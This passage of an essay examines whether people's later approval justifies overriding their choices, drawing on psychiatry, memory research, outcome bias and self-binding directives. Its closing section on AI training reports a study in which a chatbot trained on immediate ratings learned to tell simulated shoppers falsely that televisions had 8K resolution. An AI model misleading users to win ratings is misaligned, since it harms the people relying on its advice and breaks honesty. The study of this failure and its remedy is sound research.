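An intervener who wants approval would benefit almost as much from people who know they didn't make the choice but don't say so. A participant who noticed the wrong photograph but politely explained why he liked it would sound just like one who had been fooled. Likewise, a patient who knows she never agreed to stay might go along with a nurse who says "when you decided to stay with us", because arguing seems pointless.

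Choice blindness is also weaker where people care about the answer. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), magicians surveyed people in Buenos Aires just before the second round of a presidential election. They secretly reversed some of the answers and asked people to justify the altered answers. People noticed 40 percent of the reversals, and were more likely to notice when their original opinion was strong. The magicians then added up the altered answers and presented the total as evidence that each person belonged on the other side. None of those who had named a candidate changed their vote, although an earlier Swedish study had reported changes in voting intentions.

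In an online version, people let 55 percent of 4,848 reversed answers stand, but they were less confident of these answers than of their real ones. About 5 percent changed their voting intention, compared with 4 percent of people whose answers were not reversed, which is not a significant difference. So people may defend a reversed survey answer without giving up their underlying commitments. The woman who said "definitely no" to hospital would be hard to persuade that she had asked to go in, but a patient who was undecided, exhausted and half-persuaded by her family might be easier to convince. The Norwegian patients who wrongly believed they had gone into hospital voluntarily might defend the admission as their own decision, even if nobody had tried to deceive them.

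People in these experiments defend the outcome, but they can't endorse the swap because they don't know about it. If a nurse hides a drug in a patient's yoghurt and he says a month later how well he has been feeling, he is giving an opinion about his health. He may object to the hidden drug when he finds out.

### Defaults and other quiet restrictions

Few real interventions involve a card trick. Mary's employer, which enrolled her in a cheap health plan, needn't lie to her. If nobody mentions the other plan, she may never think about it, and then she won't want it. Laurin, Kay and colleagues found in *Response to restrictive policies* (2013) that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, and also when they were aware of it but had little mental capacity to spare for it.

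Mary's satisfaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what she noticed. Suppose a colleague tells her that the company chose the cheap plan to save money and that she has until Friday to switch. She might become less satisfied because she now knows the company's motive, which is a sensible reason, or because she feels steered, which is closer to reactance. Being able to switch might also lead her to look for faults in the plan, like the students who could still exchange their prints. Asking her only how satisfied she is wouldn't distinguish these reasons, and neither would asking whether she feels free, since she would probably have felt free before the colleague spoke to her.

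### Serious overrides

Nobody in these experiments lost anything of great importance, and nobody had refused anything the way a patient refuses admission. But the evidence doesn't clearly show that the effects disappear when the stakes are high. In the speed-limit study, rationalization and reactance were both strongest in the people the restriction would affect most. Serious overrides might produce more of both than a questionnaire does, perhaps in different patients or in the same patient at different times.

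Rationalization probably has a limit. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suggest that people may find some restrictions too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize even when they are certain to take effect, such as a government decision to arrange all marriages. Dax Cowart could not undo the treatment forced on him, and he condemned it for the rest of his life.

Compulsory admission also combines conditions that should push approval in opposite directions. While the order lasts, the coercion is visible and patients can often appeal, so they have less reason to accept the decision. After discharge, the stay can't be undone, which should make it easier to accept, but the threat to their freedom continues if doctors can readmit them. On this reasoning, approval should rise after discharge, and rise less among patients who expect to go back, though either pattern could result from recovery as well as rationalization.

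The Ontario smokers seem to have adjusted their memories to suit the new law. The patients in Gardner and colleagues' study did not soften their accounts of coercion in the same way, so rationalization is probably only part of the reason many of them changed their minds.

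## How memory of an episode departs from the experience

When a patient approves of her admission a month later, she is judging what she remembers of it. She may remember every event correctly and still misjudge how bad the stay was, because people don't seem to judge a past episode by adding up its moments.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished the experienced utility of an episode from its remembered utility. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain a person feels from moment to moment, added up over the whole episode. This use of "utility" goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been. If people kept an accurate running total, the two would agree, and a few extra minutes of pain could only make an episode seem worse.

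### The worst moment and the last

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience such as listening to loud drilling. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of moderate discomfort to the same fifteen minutes.

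A simple formula fits this judgment. Suppose a person's discomfort at successive moments is d₁, d₂, … , dₙ. Then

total discomfort = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

remembered discomfort = (the largest d + dₙ) / 2.

The second line is the peak-end rule, on which people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

| Ratings | Total | Peak | End | Remembered discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
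| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The peak-end formula doesn't include duration, so an hour at a steady 5 should leave the same impression as a minute at 5. Psychologists call this duration neglect. In Varey and Kahneman's study, the peak and the end together accounted for 94 percent of the variation in people's judgments, and adding duration explained only another 3 percent.

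Those people judged someone else's discomfort from a row of numbers. To test whether people make the same mistake about their own pain, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

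Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. Among the 21 who had felt clear relief as the water warmed, 17 chose it. The other 11 had felt little or no relief, and they split almost evenly. The rule predicts this, because for them the long trial ended about as badly as the short one. In a repeat of the experiment, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

Seventeen of the students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with what they chose. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

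### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) looked for the same pattern in 154 patients having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) and 133 having shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. Patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and judged the whole of it afterwards. Their judgments followed the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies took from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length made no significant difference to how patients remembered them. Kahneman and colleagues add that the doctors and nurses, who couldn't see the patients' ratings, also judged each patient's discomfort by the worst and final moments and not by the length. So a doctor can't use his own memory of a procedure to correct the patient's.

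A study like this can't show that a better ending causes a better memory, since procedures that end gently may differ in other ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman therefore ran a randomized trial with 682 patients (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003). For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but much less painful than the earlier part of the procedure.

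| | Usual procedure | Added interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The better ending improved patients' memories by only about a tenth. The difference in return rates over a median of 5.3 years could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for each patient's history, reason for coming and results. Most patients had also had a sedative, which can blur memory, though both groups took similar doses.

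A less well-known finding from the trial counts against a strict version of the peak-end rule. The patients' average pain over the whole procedure predicted their memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than their worst pain (0.44) or their final pain (0.33). The procedure's duration barely predicted them (0.10). So these patients neglected duration, but they seem to have kept some impression of the middle of the procedure.

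*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from studies of this kind. It found a large correlation, about 0.58, between the peak and end of an experience and people's later judgment of it. The correlation held up in all the conditions examined and was stronger than the effect of the duration, the beginning or the mildest moment. But a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and the average of all the moments predicted people's judgments about as well. An experience with a terrible peak and a bad end usually has a high average too, so in most studies it is unclear whether people are using the peak and end or the average. The cold-water experiment and the trial are better evidence because they changed only the ending.

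Kahneman and colleagues expected exceptions. They thought that duration might count when an episode was far longer or shorter than people expected, and that the opening moments might sometimes dominate.

### Arranging the ending

Suppose a hospital holds two women who arrive in the same state. The first would rate her distress over four days as 6, 9, 8 and 8, and a judge releases her on the fourth. The second has the same four days, but the ward keeps her for four more in a quieter room with kinder staff, and she would rate those 5, 4, 3 and 2. Her total distress is 45, and the first woman's is 31. By the peak-end rule, which averages the worst and last ratings, the first woman remembers her stay as an 8.5 and the second as a 5.5. If the second woman was well enough to leave on day four, the hospital held her for four days longer than it needed to, and those extra days may make her think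 better of it.

This is an extrapolation, since the experiments concerned episodes lasting minutes, not days. The rule also predicts only how unpleasant a person will remember an episode as being, which is one part of whether she thinks it was justified. The psychiatric surveys give the rule mixed support. Forced medication was linked to lower approval, as one would expect if the worst moment mattered most, but seclusion and restraint were not, and the English finding about satisfaction in the first week suggests that beginnings matter as well.

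The person who overrides a choice usually controls how the override ends. A hospital can discharge a patient on a good day, after a friendly talk with her favorite nurse. A father who has kept his son indoors all summer can finish with a week at the seaside. Neither need be trying to win approval. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend special gentleness at the end of a painful procedure, and it is hard to object to making the last hour of a hospital stay less unpleasant, which improves the memory and reduces the total unpleasantness. Prolonging the stay to give it a better ending also improves the memory, but by adding to the total unpleasantness. We can't tell from a patient's later approval which the hospital did, and hospitals that competed for approval might learn to do both.

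### Knowing how it turned out

The person looking back also knows what happened next, which the person deciding couldn't have known. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports an experiment in which students rated decisions after being told everything the decision-maker had known, including the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pains that have forced him to stop work. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

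Outcome bias is judging the same decision differently because of how it turned out. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the 20 students in one study whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they also showed the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a very large difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient himself had decided to go ahead, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. People rated the doctor and the patient about the same after a success, but rated the doctor lower after a failure. Anyone who decides for somebody else may therefore risk being judged more harshly if things go badly.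 Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these people thought that outcomes should count, so some of them were applying a standard they believed in. But the 44 who did not think outcomes should count still rated successes higher.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to an override, because it tested whether people would let someone else choose for them. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was picking a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them each $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. The classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. When both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again, and one became less willing. When both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had chosen more sensibly,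 because a losing draw from the unknown deck is a better reason to switch than a winning one.

Judging a decision by its outcome isn't always a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a good result is some evidence that he had good grounds. A former patient is often in this position, since she hasn't read her file and may have been too ill to follow the doctors' discussions. Her recovery is then a fair reason to think a little better of them, but it stops being one as she learns what they knew that night.

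Outcome bias makes it harder for surveys to distinguish being glad of an outcome from endorsing the decision behind it. A patient asked whether her doctors decided rightly may answer sincerely but be swayed by how well she now feels. People like the gambler's son in Howard's example, who likes the money but condemns the bet, may be rarer than philosophers assume.

Hindsight bias, a related error, is the tendency to think an event was more likely once one knows that it happened. *I knew it all along* describes the experiments by Baruch Fischhoff that made the bias famous. People read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and Fischhoff told some that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had, and some that neither had. He then asked them to ignore this and say how likely each result had been. Their estimates still favoured the result they had heard,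 even when he had warned them about the bias.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant effect among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failure, from 2024, but that report is so similar to Seda's that the two may describe the same data. Bernstein and Erdfelder (2011) cite evidence of the bias in medical diagnoses, legal decisions and elections, so the bias probably doesn't depend on Fischhoff's war story, though its size varies.

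Hindsight bias could work for or against an override. Suppose doctors hold a man because they think there is a one in five chance that he will kill himself that week. He doesn't, and a month later he feels well. Outcome bias should make him think better of the decision, because things went well. Hindsight bias may make him think worse of it, because his survival now seems to have been certain and holding him therefore seems unnecessary. If the doctors had sent him home and he had died, his family would probably think that anyone could have seen it coming. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason, unrelated to the patient's good, to hold the next patient.

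### The remembering self as judge

All of this assumes that when memory and experience disagree, memory is wrong. Writers on Kahneman's work often distinguish an experiencing self, who feels each moment, from a remembering self, who judges it afterwards. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies clarify inner workings of minds* reports that Kahneman called confusing the two a "compelling cognitive illusion." But the remembering self's view has some merit, because that self makes the decisions and has to live with the memory for years. Three mildly uncomfortable minutes could be worth enduring for a less unpleasant memory.

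Kahneman and colleagues deny that their students were making this bargain. None of the students mentioned any advantage of the long trial, and the researchers doubt that anyone who could have had a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water, so they call the choice a mistake. They are less certain about medicine. They suppose few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one, and they say there may be no simple answer about which preference should prevail. In the trial ten years later, patients agreed to take part, but nobody told them whether they were getting the added minutes.

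In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman gave a stronger reason for trusting judgments made in hindsight. He argued that the value of a life isn't the sum of its moments, because later events can change what earlier ones meant. He compared two people who each have ten years of unhappy marriage followed by happiness. One divorces, marries somebody else and regards the ten years as wasted. The other saves the marriage, and the troubles become part of how the couple learned to live together. Velleman thought the second life might be better even if both contain the same amount of happiness. If so, only someone looking back can tell which life was better.

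The cold-water students weren't making that kind of judgment. Velleman's husband knows how long the bad years lasted and has a view about what they led to, whereas the students preferred the long trial because they gave no weight to its length. One way to separate the two is to remind people of what they have left out. A student who hears again that the long trial lasted half as long again, and changes his choice, had only overlooked it. Suppose a former patient reads the diary she kept on the ward, sees that she was miserable on eleven days out of fourteen, and still says that the stay was worth it because she has been well enough to work ever since. Her approval doesn't depend on forgetting. (It may still owe something to rationalization, which a diary can't rule out.)

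She may be the best judge of whether the stay was worth it, because that is a question about her life as a whole. But if she now remembers the stay as mild, the diary is better evidence than her memory of how much it hurt during those fourteen days.

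## How much later approval can prove

A former patient may approve because they have learned something, made peace with the past or misremembered what happened. Their approval can still be evidence, but it isn't obvious how much it should change anyone's mind.

Wertheimer's *A philosophical examination of coercion for mental health issues* (1993) claims only that approval by a reasonable number of patients may show that their refusals deserved less weight. A refusal is a stronger reason not to treat a patient if she understood the offer than if she thought the nurses were poisoning her. When many patients who refused in a similar state later say that refusing was a mistake, doctors have some evidence that refusals made in that state deserve less weight.

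Gardner and colleagues remarked that the meaning of their results depends on what counts as a "reasonable" number. But no number would be enough by itself. If 70 percent of patients approve after a justified admission and 70 percent approve after an unjustified one, their approval is no evidence that an admission was justified. A rate of 30 percent could be strong evidence if hardly anyone approved of an unjustified admission.

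### Putting numbers on it

Comparing justified and unjustified admissions requires a standard for telling them apart that doesn't depend on what the patient says afterwards. If her later approval were the standard, it would make the admission right by definition, and we would learn only that she approves. So suppose an admission is right if, on that night, the patient couldn't weigh the offer of treatment and holding her was the mildest way to prevent serious harm to her. Other standards that meet the same requirement would also work.

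Let *a* be the chance that a patient later approves if her admission was right, and *b* the chance that she approves if it was wrong. The odds that it was right are the chance that it was right divided by the chance that it was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

odds after she approves = odds before × *a* / *b*

odds after she disapproves = odds before × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

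If 100 of 200 admissions were right and 100 were wrong, and *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4, then 80 of the rightly admitted patients and 40 of the wrongly admitted ones approve. If all we know about a patient is that she approves, the chance that her admission was right is 80 in 120, or 67 percent. Of the 80 patients who disapprove, 20 were rightly admitted, so the chance for a patient who disapproves is 25 percent.

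How much a patient's later approval proves depends heavily on how likely her admission was to be right in the first place. In a careful hospital where nine admissions in ten are right, her approval raises the chance that hers was right from 90 percent to about 95, and her disapproval lowers it only to 75. In the case of the woman whose file the hospital confused with someone else's, the chance starts at zero for anyone who knows about the mix-up, and her approval can't raise it.

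Now suppose that half of the patients who would have disapproved rationalize the admission and come to approve, whether or not it was right. Then 90 of the rightly admitted patients and 70 of the wrongly admitted ones approve. The chance that an approving patient was rightly admitted falls to 90 in 160, or 56 percent. Of the 40 patients who still disapprove, 10 were rightly admitted, which is 25 percent, as before.

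This holds whatever the numbers are. If a fraction *k* of the would-be disapprovers in each group come round, the share who still disapprove is (1 − *k*)(1 − *a*) among the rightly admitted and (1 − *k*)(1 − *b*) among the wrongly admitted. Dividing one by the other cancels the (1 − *k*), so a complaint is as strong as it was before. Approval is weaker, because it now multiplies the odds by

[*a* + *k*(1 − *a*)] / [*b* + *k*(1 − *b*)],

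which falls towards 1 as *k* grows, as long as *a* is greater than *b*.

Reactance has the opposite effect. If a fraction *m* of the would-be approvers in each group turn against the admission because they resent the compulsion, the shares who approve are (1 − *m*)*a* and (1 − *m*)*b*. The (1 − *m*) cancels in the ratio of these shares, so approval is as strong evidence as before, but complaints become weaker evidence. If both effects occur, the chance of approval is *k* + (1 − *k* − *m*)*a* after a right admission and *k* + (1 − *k* − *m*)*b* after a wrong one.

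| | Approve, if rightly admitted | Approve, if wrongly admitted | Chance the admission was right, if she approves | Chance the admission was right, if she disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Half of would-be disapprovers rationalize | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Half of would-be approvers turn against it | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| A quarter do each | 65% | 45% | 59% | 39% |
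| Half do each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, asking the patient is no better than tossing a coin. This happens whenever *k* and *m* add up to 1, however large the difference between *a* and *b*.

So if people mostly come to accept what others did to them, a complaint is better evidence than thanks, but there will be fewer complaints. In the example, rationalization cut them from 80 to 40. A hospital director who counted complaints might think that admissions had improved, although just as many were wrong.

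The calculation doesn't depend on whether the patients are sincere. A patient who says "yes" because she fears the doctors will readmit her has the same effect on the numbers as one who has persuaded herself to approve.

### What the numbers assume

The result about complaints depends on rationalization being equally common among people rightly and wrongly admitted, and it may not be. The old clown whose father broke his legs had lost so much that he had a strong motive to think well of the decision. If people harmed by a bad override need more consolation than people helped by a good one, they may rationalize more. Suppose that a quarter of the would-be disapprovers come to approve after a right admission and three quarters after a wrong one. Then 85 percent of both groups approve, and neither thanks nor complaints are evidence of whether an admission was right. If the gap were wider, approval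 would be slight evidence that the admission was wrong.

People could also rationalize right admissions more often than wrong ones. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suggested that people may find some restrictions too abhorrent to rationalize, and wrongful confinement might be one. If three quarters of those who would otherwise disapprove come round after a right admission, and only a quarter after a wrong one, the approval rates are 95 and 55 percent. The chance that the admission was right is then 63 percent if the person approves and only 10 percent if they disapprove. Disapproval would be stronger evidence of a wrong admission than it was without any rationalization.

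A more basic problem is that the patient surveys measured only the share of all patients who approved, not *a* or *b*. In ten European countries, that share was about 63 percent after three months. With 63 percent approval, only about a third of the admissions were right if *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, but more than four fifths were right if *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3.

Interviewing more patients would reduce chance error, but it couldn't distinguish learning from rationalization when nobody knows how common rationalization is. Suppose that 80 percent of a very large sample approve. With the original values of *a* and *b*, this would happen if every admission had been right and nobody had rationalized. It would also happen if every admission had been wrong and two thirds of the patients who would otherwise have disapproved had rationalized.

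To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers would have to sort admissions into right and wrong ones without relying on what the patients later said, which Gardner and colleagues had no way of doing. Independent psychiatrists could review the case notes without seeing the later interviews, but they might share the assumptions of the admitting doctors, who also wrote the notes. Administrative errors, like the confused file, would be rarer but clearer cases of wrong admission, and asking those patients what they now think would give a rough idea of *b*.

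*Endorsement of personal benefit of outpatient commitment* (2003) comes fairly close to such a measurement. It concerns people whom courts had ordered to continue psychiatric treatment while living in the community. At the end of the study, most did not endorse the order's benefits, either because they didn't think it had helped them stick to their treatment or because they didn't think they needed more. But those who had done well were roughly twice as likely to see a benefit.

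If that means twice the proportion, approval doubles the odds that the treatment went well, as in the first row of the table. But a good result doesn't prove that the decision was right. A clinician deciding whether to renew an order can also see for herself whether the patient has been doing well, so his opinion may add little. The study concludes that clinicians should base such decisions on clinical and other data, and that there is little support for relying on "gratitude".

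### Better ways of asking

Researchers could make later approval more informative by changing whom they ask, what they ask, and when. Nobody has compared approval among patients whom doctors held in hospital with approval among similar patients whom doctors sent home. Suppose that 63 percent of the patients held say the decision was right, and 60 percent of those sent home say the same about theirs. The two figures add up to 123 percent, so if the groups are alike, at least 23 percent of patients would have approved of either decision. More than a third of the approval among the patients held would then come from people who would also have approved of being sent home. If only 20 percent of the patients sent home thought the doctor had been right, the 63 percent approval would be much stronger evidence for the admissions.

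It also matters whether people are asked about the decision or its result. Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, surveyed 704 patients, or their relatives, a year after treatment in a German intensive care unit for neurological emergencies. Many of the patients had been unable to consent, so the doctors had mostly acted without consent rather than against a refusal. The researchers asked whether the patients would consent to the same emergency treatment again, given how they were now. Among patients with little or no disability, 94 percent said they would, compared with 76 percent of those with mild to moderate disability and 19 percent of those with severe disability. Satisfaction with the hospital stay was above 90 percent overall and didn't differ with the result.

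The 19 percent is hardly a verdict on the doctors, who had to act before anyone knew how disabled the patient would be. The question told people to take their present condition into account, and they did. (Relatives answered for 102 of the 161 severely disabled patients, so it isn't always the patients' own view either.)

In another study, approval depended much less on the outcome. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that 52 of 58 patients, or relatives answering for them, approved in retrospect of the patient's surgery for a brain haemorrhage. That included all 8 patients who had left hospital in good condition and 44 of the 50 who had left in poor condition. All 27 patients who answered for themselves approved. When nearly everyone approves, approval does little to distinguish one case from another. *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable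 outcome* gives a possible reason, suggesting that stroke survivors who don't regret an operation may have adapted to a disability they would once have thought unacceptable. Adaptation isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may have discovered that such a life is better than they feared. But if they would have adapted to any result they survived, their approval says little about whether operating was wise.

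A better question would be whether the doctors decided rightly given what they knew at the time. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that the result will still influence people's answers. Researchers could partly avoid this by describing a different patient with the same symptoms and odds and asking what the doctors should have done for her, without saying how she fared.

That question is worth asking only if the former patient knows what the doctors knew. She may not know, for instance, that one doctor had wanted to send her home. If she approves both before and after seeing her file, the two answers together are stronger evidence than either alone. In the model, showing patients their files should lower *b*, because some will learn that they were wrongly admitted, and should affect *a* much less.

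The person who asks patients whether they now approve should have nothing to gain from the answer. A ward that runs its own survey may ask patients on their best day or omit those who left angry. Gardner and colleagues avoided some of this bias by working independently of the clinical staff.

Asking patients at several points would show when they change their minds, which would hint at why. A patient who comes to approve of her treatment on the day a judge rejects her appeal is more likely to be adjusting to the inevitable than one who does so after reading her old letters. An opinion that lasts through a year of ordinary life, including some bad weeks, is probably better evidence than one from the week of discharge. None of this is conclusive, because rationalization can last too.

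Researchers also have to count the people who never answer. Suppose that 80 percent of rightly admitted patients agree to a later interview but only 50 percent of wrongly admitted ones do, and that *a*, *b* and the even starting odds are as in the first example. Then a patient's silence lowers the chance that her admission was right to 29 percent, nearly as far as a complaint would. Researchers who leave silent patients out of a report are treating their silence as no evidence. Nobody knows the real response rates for the two groups, because finding them again requires knowing which admissions were right.

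Even if researchers met all of these conditions, they would learn how much weight past patients' approval deserves. The doctor would still have to decide whether the next patient is like those patients.

### Asking beforehand

A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, is a document in which a person, while well, agrees to compulsory treatment during a future episode of mental illness, even if she refuses it then. Ulysses is the Latin name for Odysseus, Dworkin's man at the mast. These directives are a form of advance authorization, meaning permission a person gives beforehand for a specified override that will affect her.

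Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that a British charity had sent to its mailing list. People with bipolar disorder are often quite well between episodes of mania or depression, so they can use their experience of past episodes to plan for the next one. Of 932 respondents who reported the diagnosis, 77 percent thought it a good idea to respect a person's advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Thirteen percent were undecided and 10 percent were against it.

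The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of these people had written down. The idea was endorsed by 463 of them and rejected by 65, while 37 were ambivalent. Of those who endorsed it, 411 wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One respondent, who already had an arrangement allowing staff to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Support was at least as high among the 193 people who had experienced detention, of whom 165 were in favour.

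These figures probably overstate support for compulsory treatment. Only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, and those who did were probably more interested in advance planning than the rest. The question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. It also asked about respecting whatever a care plan contains, which might be a request to stay out of hospital, so people who answered "yes" weren't always endorsing compulsory treatment.

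A directive nevertheless avoids several of the problems with later approval. The patient gives permission before the override, so the override can't have produced it, and it can't reflect knowledge of how the treatment turned out. The doctor can also read the directive on the night he needs it. Because it is a permission, it addresses the complaint that the decision was hers, as well as giving evidence that the doctor is right.

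A person usually writes a directive consenting to future admission after an earlier episode, so rationalization or faulty memory may still affect her view of that episode. But signing exposes her to being held again, a risk she doesn't take by making peace with a past admission. Someone who had merely reconciled herself to what happened would have little reason to sign. Her willingness to go through it again is therefore better evidence than her thanks, and a researcher could ask former patients whether they would be willing even where the law doesn't recognise directives.

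The difficulty comes when the person objects. Odysseus's crew had no doubt that the Sirens' song was controlling him, but doctors may be less sure that a patient's judgment is impaired.

A woman at the start of a manic episode may sleep three hours a night and spend her savings, yet still explain quite coherently why she doesn't want to go to hospital. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that doctors are usually meant to enforce Ulysses contracts despite the patient's resistance, at a time when she is probably legally competent. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, these contracts differ from other advance directives partly because the person can't revoke them in the circumstances for which she wrote them.

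Sun's verdict on the canyon swing is awkward for defenders of directives, because that woman had also given an instruction beforehand and refused when the moment came. They have to say that mania differs from fear, because a frightened woman on a cliff knows what she is refusing and why. Most respondents in the British survey would agree. But 26 of the 65 who rejected directives said that their thinking when unwell is valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and another described mania as a happy and productive time.

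If the woman has lost the capacity to decide, the directive doesn't override a competent refusal, but doctors may already have the power to treat her without it. If she still has capacity, doctors would need the directive to treat her against her will, but it is hard to see why her decision in March should override her decision in June. This suggests that directives are either unnecessary or unjustified, except where the law allows compulsory admission only for people who are dangerous. There, someone may be too ill to decide but not yet dangerous enough to be admitted. Stone thought the courts had abandoned these patients, and a directive could let doctors help them without overriding a competent choice.

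The Netherlands has had legally enforceable self-binding directives since 2008. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said they never reach the level of danger the law otherwise requires, so without the directive nobody could arrange an admission in time. The interviewees also found it difficult to decide when to activate a directive. Few people have completed one, and doctors rarely provide compulsory care based on one, partly because the legal procedure is slow and complicated.

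Gergel and colleagues argue that patients worry much less than ethicists about doctors acting too early. Only 12 of 565 respondents raised the point, and most seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they had clearly lost the ability to decide. But the survey asked an open question about their reasons, and people often fail to mention a risk nobody has asked them about. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles on the arguments for and against these directives. According to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives*, the researchers now want pilot projects with directives that depend on a loss of capacity, help in drafting them and an independent review.

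If a person's judgment when well should prevail over her judgment when ill, it should also prevail when she has written in advance that she never wants a certain drug. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Dutch doctors may treat a psychiatric patient against the preferences in her directive if she meets the legal criteria for compulsory care. There may be good reasons for that, such as the safety of other people. But a doctor who follows directives only when he agrees with them isn't deferring to the patient's judgment when well.

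A directive can also go out of date. The woman may have found a new drug that works, or had a child since she signed, and her refusal may rest on that rather than her illness. The Dutch interviewees thought that too few directives were reviewed and updated, and that it helped to evaluate the compulsory care afterwards. Her later judgment has a modest use here, even if it proves nothing about the last admission. Once she is well, somebody can ask whether she wants to keep the directive, and if she withdraws it, the doctors no longer have her permission for the next time.

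## AI systems trained on people's later judgments

Developers train AI assistants on people's judgments, so an assistant's behaviour shifts towards whatever people judged favourably. A hospital that surveys its former patients, by contrast, can ignore the answers. For AI assistants, it therefore matters when people give their judgments and whether the assistant has had a chance to change their minds first.

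### Ratings given too early

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how developers usually train an assistant. They first train a language model on a very large amount of text. People then compare its answers, and the developers train another model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers use these predictions as scores to train the assistant further, so that it produces more of the answers people would probably rate highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers now also use other methods, such as examples generated from a written description of how the assistant should behave, but human ratings still play a central part.

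Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. Someone who has asked which television to buy, for example, has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice has shaped that guess. Training on such ratings therefore favours advice that makes people expect a good result, whether or not they get one.

One remedy is to let people see the result before they rate the AI. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, mainly in an imaginary online shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The shopper couldn't see the features but needed a particular one, such as 8K resolution. He questioned the chatbot and then bought a product or left. To train the chatbot, the researchers had a larger language model play the shopper, simulate what happened after the purchase, and compare the chatbot's performances. In one version, the larger model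 compared them straight after the conversation, and in the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

They measured the real benefit to the shopper separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

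When the simulated shopper rated immediately, the shopper's satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to say that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the shopper rated with hindsight, satisfaction and real benefit rose together, and the chatbot said that no television had 8K resolution. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses showed much the same difference.

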